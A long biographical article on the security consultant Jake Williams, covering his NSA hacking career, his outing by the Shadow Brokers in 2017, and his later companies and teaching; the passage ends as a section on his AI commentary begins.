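# Jake Williams (MalwareJake): from NSA hacker to security consultant and commentator on AI

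## Army service and five years in the NSA's hacking unit

Jake Williams, who goes by MalwareJake online, is an American computer security consultant. From 2008 to 2013 he was a hacker for the National Security Agency (NSA), the part of the US Defense Department that eavesdrops on foreign communications and breaks into foreign computer networks. He is now vice president of research and development at the security company Hunter Strategy. He also teaches at the SANS Technology Institute, a college for security professionals, whose faculty profile *Jake Williams* lists him as an associate professor.

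Few government hackers are publicly known by name, and Williams did not choose to be. In April 2017 the Shadow Brokers, an unidentified group that was publishing stolen NSA hacking tools, revealed his former job on Twitter. He has since commented often on hacking, including hacking with the help of AI, and his NSA experience is part of what he sells. IANS Research, a firm that advises corporate security chiefs, advertises "the outed NSA hacker" among its experts (IANS's *Jake Williams*, 2024). How much that background supports his commentary depends on what he did in government and for how long, and the published accounts do not fully agree.

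### Paramedic, soldier, systems engineer

Williams served in Army military intelligence before he joined the NSA, according to the New York Times, which interviewed him in November 2017 for a report on the agency's losses (published in Hawaii's Star-Advertiser as *Security breach, spilled secrets have shaken NSA to its core*). He was then 40 and a former paramedic. In a Trend Micro video interview, *Become the Hunter* (2020), he said he had been a paratrooper, had done "actual tactical work" and had spent "a number of years" in the military. The two accounts are compatible, since intelligence soldiers also serve in parachute units. Neither account gives his dates of service, rank or unit, and it is unclear whether he was a paramedic before, during or after his time in the Army.

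The dated record of Williams's career starts in January 2004 and comes from one page, Stackforce's *Jacob Williams*, a recruitment profile that looks like a copy of his LinkedIn CV. From then until January 2008, he was a senior systems engineer at Dell Services in Augusta, Georgia. He designed networks of computers running Linux and Solaris (operating systems common on servers), wrote software to move data securely between them, and checked the machines for security violations. Toward the end of the job, he also studied for a master's degree in information assurance, the protection of data and the systems that hold it, at what is now Capitol Technology University.

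The next entry, for April 2008 to July 2013, lists only his employer, the Defense Department, and his job title, "Vulnerability Analyst". Williams worked in Tailored Access Operations (TAO), the NSA unit that broke into foreign networks to gather intelligence.

### What Tailored Access Operations did

A biography of Rob Joyce, who ran TAO from 2013 to 2017, in the national security publication The Cipher Brief describes the unit as the part of the NSA that supplied tools and expertise in "computer network exploitation" for foreign intelligence. Exploitation here means getting into a network to collect information rather than to damage it. TAO began as a side project in an engineering building at Fort Meade, the NSA's headquarters in Maryland. According to the Star-Advertiser report, which draws on a dozen former officials, the unit outgrew the building, moved into an office park in nearby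 Laurel and added teams in Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii and Texas.

Its analysts started with a list of the information they wanted and the places likely to hold it, such as a Chinese official's home computer or the network of a Russian oil company. Experienced operators then devised a way in. This often requires an exploit, which is code that uses a software flaw to gain access or control. The most prized flaws are zero-days, which the software's maker does not yet know about and so has had no days to fix. The term also refers to exploits that use these flaws. Once the experienced operators had gained access, junior operators extracted the information.

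TAO left implants, small programs that search for material of interest, on the target's machines for months or even years, and these automatically sent files back to the NSA. The same implants could also read email, and they could be used for sabotage by quietly altering data or serving as the starting point for an attack. In an operation called Olympic Games, TAO's implants made uranium centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant destroy themselves.

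A software update can close the hole an exploit depends on, so TAO's operators went through every Windows update and every new iPhone for fresh weaknesses. That practice is behind a long argument about the NSA's two duties, to gather intelligence and to protect computer systems. When the agency tells a manufacturer about a flaw, it loses a way in, but the manufacturer can protect all its customers, who would otherwise stay exposed to anyone else who found the same flaw. In 2017 the agency said it reported more than 90 percent of the flaws it found and kept only the most valuable for its own hackers. That is less reassuring than it sounds, because the most valuable flaws are presumably also the most dangerous in other hands.

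In 2013 the German magazine Der Spiegel published the ANT catalogue, a leaked price list of about fifty hacking tools and surveillance devices that NSA staff could order. Jack Rhysider, host of the hacking podcast Darknet Diaries, which later interviewed Williams, thinks the items were equipment for TAO. One of them, COTTONMOUTH, looked like an ordinary USB plug, recorded the data passing through it and sent it by radio to a nearby receiver. It cost $20,000 apiece. Another, JETPLOW, replaced the built-in software of a Cisco firewall, a device that filters traffic into a network, and gave the NSA a hidden way past it. The leak contained only descriptions of the tools.

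In 2015 the Russian security firm Kaspersky published a report on hackers it called the Equation Group, widely identified as TAO. The NSA folded TAO into a new Directorate of Operations in 2016, though people kept using the old name. Another reorganisation is now under way. Otto (2026), in *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’*, reported that the former NSA director Paul Nakasone thinks faster cyberthreats probably make an AI-focused restructuring necessary.

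### Why the CV said "vulnerability analyst"

The NSA classified much of TAO's work as "exceptionally controlled information". At first staff could store it only in safes, but the agency allowed locked filing cabinets after the combined weight of the safes threatened the building. Nobody could describe such work on a public CV. "Vulnerability Analyst" at the Defense Department was accurate, since the NSA is part of that department, but it omitted the agency's name and didn't indicate whether the analyst looked for weaknesses to repair them or to use them.

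Williams told Darknet Diaries that the entry drew no attention because so many people in the security business had worked for the Defense Department. Admitting that he had worked for the NSA, and as a hacker, would have been "a whole different level", he said. His biographies from that time also left out the NSA. One from 2016, on the website of the investigations firm Digital Forensics, describes work for "various cleared government agencies in information security roles", where "cleared" means that the staff hold security clearances.

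He also had a public career before he left the Defense Department. From March 2010 he taught students to take apart malicious software for the security firm HBGary and was chief scientist at a consultancy, CSRgroup. In March 2013 he spoke at Black Hat Europe, a conference for security researchers, about how attackers can use services like Dropbox to get traffic past a company's firewall. The security blog Corelan introduced him as a speaker from CSR Group (*BlackHatEU2013*, 2013). By the dates on his CV, he left the department four months after the conference. He founded his own firm, Rendition Infosec, the same year.

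### From intelligence work to security testing

Red teaming and incident response are two branches of private security where someone with this history is useful. A red team is a group of specialists that an organisation hires to test its defences by attacking it. Incident response means finding, containing and removing an intruder after a break-in.

Williams told Trend Micro about a client that feared Chinese state hackers. His red team copied the known methods of one such group, APT22, including the traces its tools leave behind. The client's staff noticed the intrusion and called in an outside incident response firm, which concluded that APT22 had broken in. Even the few people at the client who knew about the exercise did not realize this was the test, and they asked Williams's team to stop because a real attack was in progress. This is Williams's own account, and he did not name the client.

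Williams says his time as an intelligence hacker gave him the habit of asking what an intruder wants. Many testers aim for administrator rights over the whole network and count that as success. In another exercise, his team targeted a retailer that also did commercial printing. They tricked store managers with deceptive messages and used the managers' access to reach a shared folder of documents that customers had sent in to print, many of them legal papers. The team didn't need administrator rights, because a spy would already have had the documents. TAO worked in the same order, starting with a list of wanted information and then choosing the technique.

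### A designation, an award and two prizes

One of three distinctions that recur in his biographies is the NSA designation Master Computer Network Exploitation Operator, which IANS lists. InfoconDB's *Jake Williams*, a conference database entry, describes him as "one of only a handful of people" ever to hold the certification. The title clearly refers to the kind of intrusion TAO existed to carry out. Neither biography gives the requirements, the date or the number of holders, and "a handful" may just be the wording of a speaker's introduction.

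The second distinction is an Exceptional Civilian Service Award, but the biographies disagree about who gave it. SANS's instructor profile, *Jake Williams*, describes it as an NSA award that goes to fewer than 20 people a year. IANS and the conference Wild West Hackin' Fest also credit the NSA. InfoconDB and SCYTHE, a security company where he worked in 2022, credit the Defense Department, but their texts share whole phrases, so they probably come from a single draft and should count as one source. The NSA is more likely, because the SANS version is the most specific and someone could easily write "Defense Department" for one of its agencies, as Williams's own CV did. Such a slip would not matter much, but none of the five gives a year or a reason for the award, and all of them presumably rely on Williams.

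The prizes are easier to check, at least in part. Since 2006 the Defense Department's Cyber Crime Center had run a yearly online contest in digital forensics, the recovery of evidence from computers and storage devices. *Cyber Crime Center's Digital Challenge Spans Globe* (Pellerin, 2010) describes teams of up to four people working on problems such as breaking encryption, finding concealed data and examining suspicious software. The 2013 contest ran for more than ten months and had 41 exercises at five levels of difficulty, according to Defense Daily's *Northrop Grumman Wins DC3's Cyber Challenge Again*. The contests drew more than a thousand teams a year.

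Williams's biographies have him winning twice, without saying when or in which category, and that makes a difference. In 2010 there were 11 prizes, spread over overall, international, American and academic categories. The Department of Defense Cyber Crime Center's *2011 DC3 Digital Forensics Challenge Official Prizes by Sponsor* (2011) has separate awards for American high school, undergraduate and graduate teams, and a plaque for every winner. The overall titles of those years went elsewhere:

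- In 2010 a South Korean team won.
- In 2011 four Arizona State University students were the best American team and second in the world, as ASU News' *Cracking the codes* reported, so the champion came from abroad.
- In 2012 the defence contractor Northrop Grumman won, according to Dark Reading's *2012 DC3 Digital Forensics Challenge Winners* (2012), and it won again in 2013.

His two wins therefore either were category prizes or came in other years. He was a doctoral candidate at Nova Southeastern University from 2010 to 2013, so he could have entered as a graduate student, but nothing confirms that he did.

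### Five years, a decade or eighteen

Sources disagree most about how long he worked for the government. The Times reports that he spent five years in TAO, from 2008 to 2013, which Williams called an especially long tenure there. According to SC Media's contributor page, *Jake Williams*, he spent "more than a decade in the US Intelligence Community" before he founded his company. InfoconDB states that he worked with government agencies in information security for "nearly 18 years". On Darknet Diaries, Rhysider said Williams had spent almost two decades in government, including about five years in TAO.

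The figures need not conflict, since in Rhysider's version the longer ones cover more than TAO. It is an open question what else they could cover.

| Period | Dates | Length | Government service? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paramedic | Not known | Not known | Only if a public body employed him, and not as security work |
| Army | Not known | "A number of years" | Yes |
| Dell Services | January 2004 to January 2008 | 4 years | Only if he worked for a government customer |
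| Defense Department (TAO) | April 2008 to July 2013 | 5 years 3 months | Yes |
| Consulting and teaching | From March 2010 | Still continuing | Only where the client was a government body |

"More than a decade" is plausible. Army intelligence belongs to the Intelligence Community, so about five years there, added to TAO, would be enough.

Eighteen years is much harder to reach. Williams was 40 in November 2017, so he was about 18 years old in July 1995, 18 years before July 2013. Every year between those dates would have to count, including his four at Dell. Without Dell, the most he could have is about 14 years, and only if he spent no time working as a paramedic outside government and all his Army service was in information security, which is hard to reconcile with parachuting. His SANS profile suggests a later start. It calls him a "12-year veteran of information security" and includes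 a certificate from March 2016, so if the profile dates from about then, his security career began around 2004, when he joined Dell.

The figure of nearly 18 years may instead cover Williams's whole security career, with government work as only part of it. InfoconDB's biography, which dates from his time at SCYTHE in 2022, says he worked "with" agencies, which could include clients as well as employers. SCYTHE's own page says he worked with federal, state and local agencies, which sounds more like a consultant's client list than a career at the NSA. Nearly 18 years from January 2004 would end in late 2021, shortly before he joined SCYTHE. This reading fits the dates better, but it does not fit the "almost two decades" that Rhysider gave around 2019. It remains unclear when Williams entered and left the Army, and whom he served at Dell.

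## How the Shadow Brokers exposed him in 2017

Williams used a carefully worded CV to keep his NSA work out of public view for almost four years after he left the agency. The Shadow Brokers exposed him as a former NSA hacker in April 2017, eight months after they first appeared. He had been analysing their leaks for clients and on his blog, and one of his posts provoked them.

### The first tools

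On 13 August 2016 the Shadow Brokers announced from a new Twitter account that they had hacked the Equation Group. They gave away one file of tools as proof and put another up for auction. Williams was at a client's site that morning, dealing with a break-in. He told Darknet Diaries that staff at his company, Rendition Infosec, alerted him to the tweet, and he paused the job to download the free file.

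According to The Daily Beast's *Hackers Warn Trump to Get Back in Line on Syria* (2017), the file held dozens of programs for keeping hidden access to a machine and ten exploits, two of them for unknown flaws in Cisco network equipment. Williams's client had old Cisco equipment that some of the tools could break into, so he had to work out how exposed it was, and then do the same for his other clients. He would not say whether he had seen the tools before, only that they "looked legit".

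At the auction, the group wanted 1 million bitcoins, then worth about $600 million, for the password to the other file. The first day brought in $937. About half of Williams's colleagues thought the free file was a sample from a genuine seller. The rest thought the auction was an information operation, meant to influence what people think rather than to make money. Williams went back and forth but leaned towards the second view. At the end of October the group published a list of internet addresses, supposedly of servers that the NSA had infected or used to launch attacks, and Rendition searched its clients' traffic records for them.

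### A tool for editing event logs

In January 2017 the group offered a set of Windows tools for about $680,000. This time it showed only a screenshot of names and prices, which Williams went through on his blog. Dark Reading's *Shadow Brokers Offers Database of Windows Exploits for Sale* (2017) quotes his post at length. He was most concerned about a plugin for editing Windows event logs.

Windows logs what happens on a computer, such as who logged in and when, and investigators use the log to reconstruct break-ins. Intruders could already switch off the logging or wipe the whole log, but Windows records that too, so the investigator at least knows that someone interfered. A tool that removes single entries leaves a log that looks complete. Williams warned that if the group released the code, it would "undermine the reliability of event logs in forensic investigations". He later said that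 specialists like him already knew some attackers could do this, but that textbooks taught it was impossible and most specialists had no public tool to point to. Investigators would now have to look for gaps, such as a logout without a login.

He was right that the tool was important, although the damage had limits. The security firm mnemonic (2017) found that the tools the group released in April could delete single log records. But other traces on a machine usually corroborate the log, and by December Fox-IT's *Detection and recovery of NSA’s covered up tracks* (2017) had described how to find and restore the hidden entries.

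Williams also noticed that one item in the screenshot might be a zero-day for SMB, the system Windows computers use to share files. He reasoned that the asking price was far too high for a flaw Microsoft already knew about. He had little evidence, but the most destructive tool in the April release did attack SMB. On 12 January the group gave away 61 Windows files and announced its retirement.

### The argument from timing

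The retirement lasted until Saturday 8 April, two days after the United States fired missiles at a Syrian airbase. The group published the password to the auction file, along with an open letter scolding President Trump for the strike on Russia's ally. Williams responded with a blog post whose title began "Russia crosses Rubicon". He argued that the leaks tended to arrive when Russian hacking was in the news, and that each one moved attention from Russia to the NSA's losses. These are the main coincidences that he, Darknet Diaries and The Daily Beast mention:

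| News | What the Shadow Brokers did | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| October 2016: Vice President Biden says the US is "sending a message" to Putin about election hacking | Published the list of internet addresses | About two weeks |
| 15 December 2016: President Obama promises action over the hacking | Posted screenshots of unreleased files | One day |
| January 2017: US intelligence agencies publish material on the Democratic Party hack | Offered the Windows tools for sale | Days |
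| 6 April 2017: US missile strike in Syria | Released the password and the letter to Trump | Two days |

The pattern is good evidence that the group followed relations between the US and Russia and reacted to them. It did so openly in its October message, which mocked Biden, and its April message, which was about Syria. The pattern is much weaker evidence of who the group was, because anyone who read the news could have timed leaks this way, including someone who wanted Russia to take the blame. Russian hacking was in the American news almost constantly during those months, so a leak on nearly any date would have fallen close to some story about it. A fair test would also count the big stories that no leak followed.

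Williams sometimes claimed more than the timing could support. He later said the post had allowed that the timing might be a coincidence. But in January he had told eWEEK (*Hacking Group 'ShadowBrokers' Release NSA Exploits, Then Go Dark*) that he thought the group was a front for Russian intelligence, and in April he told The Daily Beast that it was "almost certainly the Russian government".

Edward Snowden, many US officials and others agreed with him, and some arguments did not depend on dates. In *Who Are the Shadow Brokers?*, the security expert Bruce Schneier reasoned by elimination. Criminals would have used the tools themselves, and a whistleblower would probably not have waited three years to release them. That left a state able to hack the NSA and willing to anger it, and Schneier could think only of Russia and China. But he was troubled by an obvious objection, that the tools were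 worth far more to Russia if kept secret. The Shadow Brokers denied being Russian and pointed out that US government reports on Russian hacking did not mention them.

### Naming Williams

The day after the post, Williams woke up in a hotel in Orlando, where he was teaching a SANS course on writing exploits. His phone had more notifications than it could count. The Shadow Brokers had replied to him in three tweets on 9 April. They said he had a "big mouth" for a former Equation Group member. They mentioned "OddJob", "Windows BITS persistence" and "CCI", and asked whether he had talked to Q Group, the NSA's counterintelligence arm. They added that they did not usually out members but had made an exception. Williams, who also had a fever, taught and worked until nine that night and was glad of the distraction.

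Five days later the group published its most damaging release, which included EternalBlue, an exploit that let an attacker break into Windows computers remotely through SMB. In *Equation Group Dump Analysis and Full RCE on Win7 on MS17-010*, Justin Elze (2017) at first reported a successful attack on a fully updated machine, then found that the machine lacked a fix Microsoft had issued in March. According to Schneier, the NSA had warned Microsoft. Many owners had not installed the fix, and in May the WannaCry ransomware, which locked people's files and demanded payment, used the exploit to spread to hundreds of thousands of computers.

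### Did the group know, or guess?

The group was right about Williams, but it could have guessed his old job. His CV listed the Defense Department, he was an expert on malicious software, and his company operated from Augusta, Georgia, where the NSA has a regional centre.

Williams rejects this explanation. He told Darknet Diaries "with high confidence" that the group was not guessing, but said he could not explain why. He had earlier told the Wall Street Journal (McMillan and Harris, 2017, *In Modern Cyber War, the Spies Can Become Targets, Too*) that he at first thought the group held only a limited set of tools, but changed his mind because some of the terms in its tweets reflected an understanding of the work he had done. He told the New York Times that the group had "operational insight" that most of his fellow operators lacked.

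Outsiders can check only part of this. The group released software called OddJob five days after the tweets, so it presumably already had the files. That doesn't show it could connect OddJob with Williams, since it could have mentioned any TAO tool to anyone it suspected of having worked there. BITS is a Windows service that transfers files in the background, and "persistence" is hackers' term for staying on a machine after it restarts, but McMillan and Harris found no public explanation of what the phrase referred to.

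Marcy Wheeler, the journalist behind the national security site emptywheel, concluded that the Shadow Brokers had been wrong about who was NSA more often than right. In *Shadow Brokers and the “Second Source”* (2017), she noted that the tweets about Williams also threatened Matt Suiche, a security researcher, as if he were NSA too. Suiche is a French citizen and says he never worked for the agency, as CyberScoop's *Shadow Brokers grow increasingly aggressive, threaten to dox former U.S. spy* reported. In June the group thought it had exposed another Twitter user, @drwolfff, as a former NSA employee, but he turned out to be someone else.

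The group was wrong twice and right once, though one of the errors is debatable because the group told Suiche only that he was next. The errors show that it sometimes guessed, but not that it guessed about Williams. Wheeler was disputing a different claim, that the Shadow Brokers must be an NSA insider, and she accepted that the tweets about Williams showed some inside knowledge. Williams himself thought the writer either was an insider or had stolen a lot of data.

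The group could also plausibly have learned about Williams's work from NSA files. The leaked files date from 2013 or earlier, a period that overlaps with his years in TAO, and those released on 14 April had four names in their metadata, the hidden information about who created or edited a file. A person familiar with the matter told the Journal that at least one of the four had worked for the NSA. Williams was not among them, but the group may have had unpublished files that named him. It probably knew that he had worked in TAO. Only he and the NSA can compare the tweets with what he did there, so outsiders have only his word for how much the group knew about his operations.

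### The fear of arrest abroad

After the tweets, Williams's business partner replaced the post on the company's website with a single paragraph that contained almost no information. Williams thought the tweets might also have been a warning to other former NSA staff not to comment.

The NSA did not contact him. "I do not feel the government has my back", he said in the Times report that the Star-Advertiser reprinted seven months later. He had not contacted the government either, and in June he told CyberScoop that law enforcement was already watching the Shadow Brokers' Twitter account.

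He worried more that another country would prosecute him. Breaking into a foreign network on a government's orders can still be a crime in the country where the network is. Former officials told McMillan and Harris that governments had long kept a "gentleman's agreement" to let state hackers stay anonymous, which protected them in practice. The United States began naming them in 2014, when it indicted five Chinese military hackers. It charged seven Iranians in 2016 and two Russian intelligence officers in March 2017, a few weeks before the tweets. "We've fired first," Williams told the Journal. "This is us taking flak."

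A Justice Department spokesman said the 2014 charges were different because they were about breaking into companies for economic gain, which no government should condone. Wheeler had already argued in April 2017, in emptywheel's *The Doxing of Equation Group Hackers Raises Questions About the Legal Role*, that most of the conduct in that indictment was the theft of information about international negotiations, which the US regularly asks its own hackers to steal. She also compared the hackers with soldiers, who can kill for their country without facing prosecution abroad for the rest of their lives. State hackers had no such settled protection, and US prosecutors were helping to set the norm that denied it to them.

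Williams could be arrested in one country on a charge brought by another. He told Darknet Diaries that for each trip he asked whether he, or just his unit, had targeted a country, and then whether his destination would extradite him to it. Canada's arrest of a Huawei executive at an airport, at the request of the US, showed him that this could happen before a traveller reached customs. The April release made the risk harder to judge. Besides tools, it contained records of an NSA operation against a company that connected Middle Eastern banks to the Swift payment network, so Williams concluded that the group had details of what the NSA had done as well as how. He could not know what the group was passing to governments in private.

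Williams already had this worry in March 2016, a year before anyone named him, when he wrote a post about the risk that US indictments would bring retaliation against people like him. Wheeler's article links to the post.

He cancelled a business trip to Singapore and turned down other opportunities. By November 2017 he was travelling abroad again, but in 2019 he still avoided some countries. In 2018 he gave a talk on the affair, *Living in the Shadow of the Shadow Brokers* (Williams, 2018), at a SANS conference for investigators, and in the abstract he invited the audience to ask whatever they had been afraid to ask. That July the US charged 12 Russian officers over the 2016 election hacking. Williams was angry about the interference but called charging government hackers "dumb", according to iTWire's *US indictments may queer pitch for ex-NSA hackers* (2018). He wanted sanctions that described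 the operation without naming individuals, and expected other countries to charge Americans in return.

He told Darknet Diaries in 2019 that he would be very surprised not to be on the first such list. Something close to one appeared in April 2025, when police in the Chinese city of Harbin named three people they accused of hacking the Asian Winter Games for the NSA (Fortune, 2025). Chinese officials offered a reward for information about them (Ramisha Ali, 2025, *China accuses US of cyberattack during Asian Winter Games*). Williams was not one of the three, but the alleged attacks took place more than a decade after he left the NSA, so his absence indicates little about his own risk. The case does show that the kind of retaliation he predicted was realistic.

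### Still unidentified

Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were. Ten years after the first leak, TechCrunch's *Ghost hackers* (2026) found that authorities had never arrested and charged anyone as a member.

The best-known suspect was Harold Martin, an NSA contractor whom the FBI arrested in August 2016 with a huge collection of secret documents, including much of what the group had. He cannot have written the tweets about Williams, because he was already in custody. The group might have obtained its files from his collection, but officials told the Times that they did not think he had supplied them deliberately. He pleaded guilty over the documents he had taken, and SecurityWeek reported in 2019 that the case had ended without solving the mystery of the Shadow Brokers.

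Russia therefore remains the leading suspect, but Williams's claim that it was "almost certainly" responsible is still unproven. In 2017 he suggested that the group might have set its remaining files to publish automatically if police arrested its members. But the group went quiet that year, after a last tweet that mentioned him again.

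## Companies, courses and advisory work since 2013

People often left the NSA for better-paid jobs at private companies. According to the Star-Advertiser report, a young TAO hacker was lucky to earn $80,000, while those who left routinely found jobs at well over $100,000. Williams started his own company, Rendition Infosec. He stayed with it for about eight years, then had three employers between its sale in 2021 and his move to Hunter Strategy in 2024. For much of that time he taught and advised on the side.

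### Rendition Infosec

Williams introduced himself on Darknet Diaries as "an InfoSec dumpster fire putter-outer, basically". Besides responding to security emergencies, Rendition ran a 24-hour security operations centre from Augusta, Georgia. Analysts in such a centre watch for alerts from clients' computers and networks, dismiss the false alarms and investigate the rest. Many companies prefer to outsource this work because 24-hour coverage takes several shifts of specialists.

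Rendition's red team and incident responders worked worldwide, with staff in several countries. The imitation of APT22 and the raid on the retailer's print jobs were presumably Rendition projects, since Williams described them in 2020. The company also did digital forensics and advised clients on designing secure networks.

When the Shadow Brokers first appeared, Williams was handling a break-in for a client. He and a small team had spent several days in a conference room at the client's offices, trying to work out what the intruders had done, while a larger group helped from Augusta.

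His SANS instructor profile mentions two other cases. In one, intruders had taken control of a program that the client had written and installed on all its computers. This gave them access to every machine at once through software that defenders tend to trust because it is their own company's. Williams found the intruders by asking himself where he would have hidden. In the other case, he analysed the malicious software used in the 2015 cyberattack on Ukraine's power grid. The profile doesn't name a client for that work, and several other teams studied the same attack, so it is hard to tell how much he contributed.

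Rendition grew quickly enough to make the Inc. 5000, a ranking of fast-growing private American companies, in 2019, 2020 and 2021, according to the SANS Institute profile of its chief executive, Brandon McCrillis. Rendition Infosec's *Rendition Celebrates Inc. 5000*, a post carried by the business directory Owler, describes an evening at which a Georgia trade association honoured the state's new entrants. Despite its growth, the company appears to be small. Owler estimates that it has 25 to 100 staff and yearly revenue of no more than $5 million.

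### Founder or co-founder

The Times called Williams Rendition's founder in 2017, and he called himself that on Darknet Diaries. But a later biography on Dark Reading's contributor page describes him as the company's "former CTO and co-founder", and another on InfoconDB describes him as a "founding member".

Williams did not run Rendition alone. In April 2017 he had a business partner, who took down the blog post about the Shadow Brokers, and McCrillis was chief executive during the years of fast growth. McCrillis may have been that partner, but he is not described as a founder in his SANS profile. Most likely, Williams started Rendition and later shared the credit with someone who joined early. Either way, it is accurate to call Williams a founder, as long as that does not imply he was the only one.

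### Teaching at SANS

SANS runs short, intensive courses for people who already work in security. Williams's class in Orlando ran from 9 a.m. to 7 p.m. According to a speaker biography on Podbean, he taught at least eight SANS courses and co-wrote two of them, on memory forensics and threat intelligence.

| Course | What it covers | His part |
|---|---|---|
| Memory Forensics In-Depth | Recovering evidence from a computer's working memory, which is lost when the machine is switched off | Co-author and teacher |
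| Cyber Threat Intelligence | Working out who is attacking, how, and what they want | Co-author and teacher |
| Reverse-Engineering Malware | Taking malicious programs apart to learn what they do | Teacher |
| Advanced Exploit Development, and a course on advanced penetration testing | Writing exploits and using them in authorised tests | Teacher |
| Three courses on intrusion detection, incident handling and advanced forensics | Noticing a break-in, containing it and reconstructing it | Teacher |

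Memory forensics matters because some malware runs only in memory and leaves little or nothing on the disk. Williams also created ADD (Attention Deficit Disorder), a free toolkit that interferes with memory forensics. Investigators can use such a tool to learn how intruders might mislead them, but intruders can also use it.

He taught more with live demonstrations than slides and said he did not teach "button-clicking steps". He wanted students to be able to apply ideas from the class to cases it had not covered. He also designed exercises for NetWars, SANS's hands-on security contests, to go with the malware and memory courses.

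His own certificates come from GIAC, the certification body linked to SANS. He earned 11 between February 2012 and March 2016, seven of them before he left the Defense Department. They are a useful supplement to his NSA career because an outside body examined him and the dates are public. Oddly, he took the basic certificate, Security Essentials, in June 2015, three months after an advanced one in exploit research. It was probably required for the highest certificate, Security Expert, which he earned nine months later.

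### IANS and the outed hacker

In 2018 Williams joined the faculty of IANS Research, a business that companies pay to advise their security chiefs. Its faculty are practitioners, most of whom have other jobs. A security chief who has to choose a product, plan for a break-in or brief the board can ask a faculty member who has dealt with it before. The faculty member gives advice, and the client does the work. IANS also supplies daily briefings and material on new threats. Williams advises on incident response, forensics, penetration testing, secure network design and threat modelling, which means working out who might attack a system and how.

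IANS promises clients information that is "not influenced by vendors", but its experts can have ties to security vendors. Williams remained on the faculty while he was an executive at BreachQuest and then at SCYTHE, both of which sold products to corporate security teams. IANS may well have rules to keep experts from recommending their own products, but a client would have reason to ask about them.

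IANS has used his exposure by the Shadow Brokers to promote him. A web page that advertises him this way offers clients more than 150 experts but gives only three as examples, with him first. "Outed NSA Hacker" also heads a list of his distinctions on the firm's faculty page. The Information Systems Security Association, a professional body, also used the episode in a speaker biography, describing his past as "officially no longer a secret".

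These lines advertise NSA work that Williams had kept out of his own biographies. The Shadow Brokers disclosed that work and, in a way, vouched for it, because they were hostile to him and apparently had NSA files. He joined IANS less than a year later. It is impossible to know whether the exposure helped him get the post, but his next company mentioned his NSA past in its launch announcement.

### BreachQuest

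Williams founded BreachQuest with Shaun Gordon. It launched publicly in Dallas on 25 August 2021 with $4.4 million from investors, including two founders of the dating app Tinder. SecurityWeek's *Incident Response Firm BreachQuest Launches With $4.4 Million in Seed Funding* reported that Gordon was chief executive and Williams chief technology officer, and that BreachQuest had bought Rendition. The launch coverage does not give the purchase price. Because BreachQuest had raised so little, it probably paid at least partly in its own shares, which would have given Rendition's owners a stake in the new company.

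BreachQuest was building software called Priori to organise the response to a break-in. Responders have to work out when and where the intruder got in, collect evidence from many machines and keep track of who is doing what. In the launch announcement, BreachQuest (2021), Williams said it was "pretty shocking" that most of this coordination still happened in spreadsheets, which slowed the work and raised its cost. Priori had no public release date at launch, but Gordon told SecurityWeek that BreachQuest's own responders would start using it later that year.

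Williams made the case for the product in TechCrunch's *BreachQuest emerges from stealth with $4.4M to modernize incident response*. He argued that determined attackers will get in whatever tools a company buys, so it should prepare for a breach. His five years as an NSA hacker give that view a lot of weight. The argument is weaker for a company that no spy agency cares about, because many criminals look for easy victims and ordinary precautions may be enough to send them elsewhere. Williams admitted that preparation was "a hard sell" to managers who trusted their defences, but thought that constant news of ransomware had made the market ready.

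BreachQuest shrank from about 40 employees in February 2022 to about nine two years later, when the cyber insurer Resilience bought it, according to Coverager's *Resilience acquires BreachQuest*. By then its product had a narrower purpose. Insurance Journal (2024) described a tool that investigates business email compromise by connecting to a company's cloud office software and searching its past records. In this type of fraud, criminals take over or imitate a work email account, often to redirect a payment. It was the second-largest cause of financial loss among Resilience's clients in 2023, so the insurer had a use for a tool that made such cases cheaper to handle.

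The staff may have shrunk because the market was less ready than Williams thought, but there are other possible reasons, including the general shortage of money for start-ups after early 2022. Williams had another job by May 2022 and was not there for most of the decline.

### SCYTHE and an unnamed employer

SCYTHE, a company in Arlington, Virginia, hired him that month as executive director of cyber threat intelligence. Its software lets a security team recreate a real attacker's campaign and run it against the team's own network. Williams's red team did the same thing by hand when it imitated APT22. An accurate imitation depends on threat intelligence about which techniques a group uses and in what order. Williams had already co-written a course on threat intelligence.

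The next job on his CV is the hardest to check. According to Stackforce's copy, he worked on a machine-learning project in 2023 for an employer he does not name. The Org, a directory of company staff, mentions research that applied machine learning to security problems, but its text probably comes from the same CV. If the description is right, he had some practical experience with the technology, though it is unclear how much, before he made most of his comments on AI-enabled hacking. An IANS biography that seems to date from around this time calls him an independent consultant and a "former startup founder".

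### Hunter Labs

Hunter Strategy (2024) announced on 24 October 2024 that Williams was joining the Washington consultancy as vice president of research and development and managing director of a division called Hunter Labs. His CV lists April as his start date, which is probably right. The Org also gives April, though this is hardly independent confirmation. A speaker biography for Wild West Hackin' Fest is better evidence, because it already gave his Hunter title and appears to predate the announcement. Hunter may have delayed the announcement until it had a new division to advertise.

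Hunter Labs sells technical advice to private equity firms, venture capitalists and the offices that manage rich families' money. It offers to test a security company's product independently for investors who may not be able to tell whether it works, and to examine a company's technology before a client invests in or buys the company. It also researches new technologies and advises on product design.

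Williams had dealt with security problems affecting investors before Hunter Labs. His SANS college profile describes a cyberattack that put a private equity investment of more than $700 million on hold. The client knew of one attack, but Williams found three separate attackers in the company's network and began countering them. The profile doesn't give a date or name the companies. BreachQuest had also planned to check companies' security before mergers.

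Hunter calls the division an "incubation services lab", and Williams spoke of "identifying and nurturing" new security technologies. This work could conflict with advising investors, because an adviser who has helped to develop a product is badly placed to judge it independently. Hunter could avoid the problem by never doing both for the same product, but its announcement does not mention any such rule.

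### His posts in 2026

Williams's best-documented current posts are at Hunter and IANS. Stackforce's copy of his CV lists the Hunter job as current, and its running totals of time in each job date the copy to about April 2026. Those totals also fit a second current post that began in March 2018, when The Org lists him as joining IANS. Undated profiles are less reliable. An IANS page dated November 2024 still gave his job title as founder of Rendition, three years after BreachQuest bought it.

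His position at SANS is less clear. The Wild West Hackin' Fest biography calls him a "former senior SANS instructor", but the SANS Technology Institute lists him as an associate professor. Its page names Hunter as his employer, so it must date from 2024 or later. Both descriptions can be true because the college is separate from the training business, where he taught classes like the one in Orlando. He seems to have given up the training courses and kept the college title, though how much he still teaches at the college is uncertain.

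## His public commentary and his claims about AI-enabled hacking

By 2019 Williams's Twitter account, MalwareJake, had about 50,000 followers. Reporters covering a hack need someone to explain it quickly, and Williams had done that in public during the Shadow Brokers leaks. His exposure as a former NSA hacker probably made him more useful to the press.

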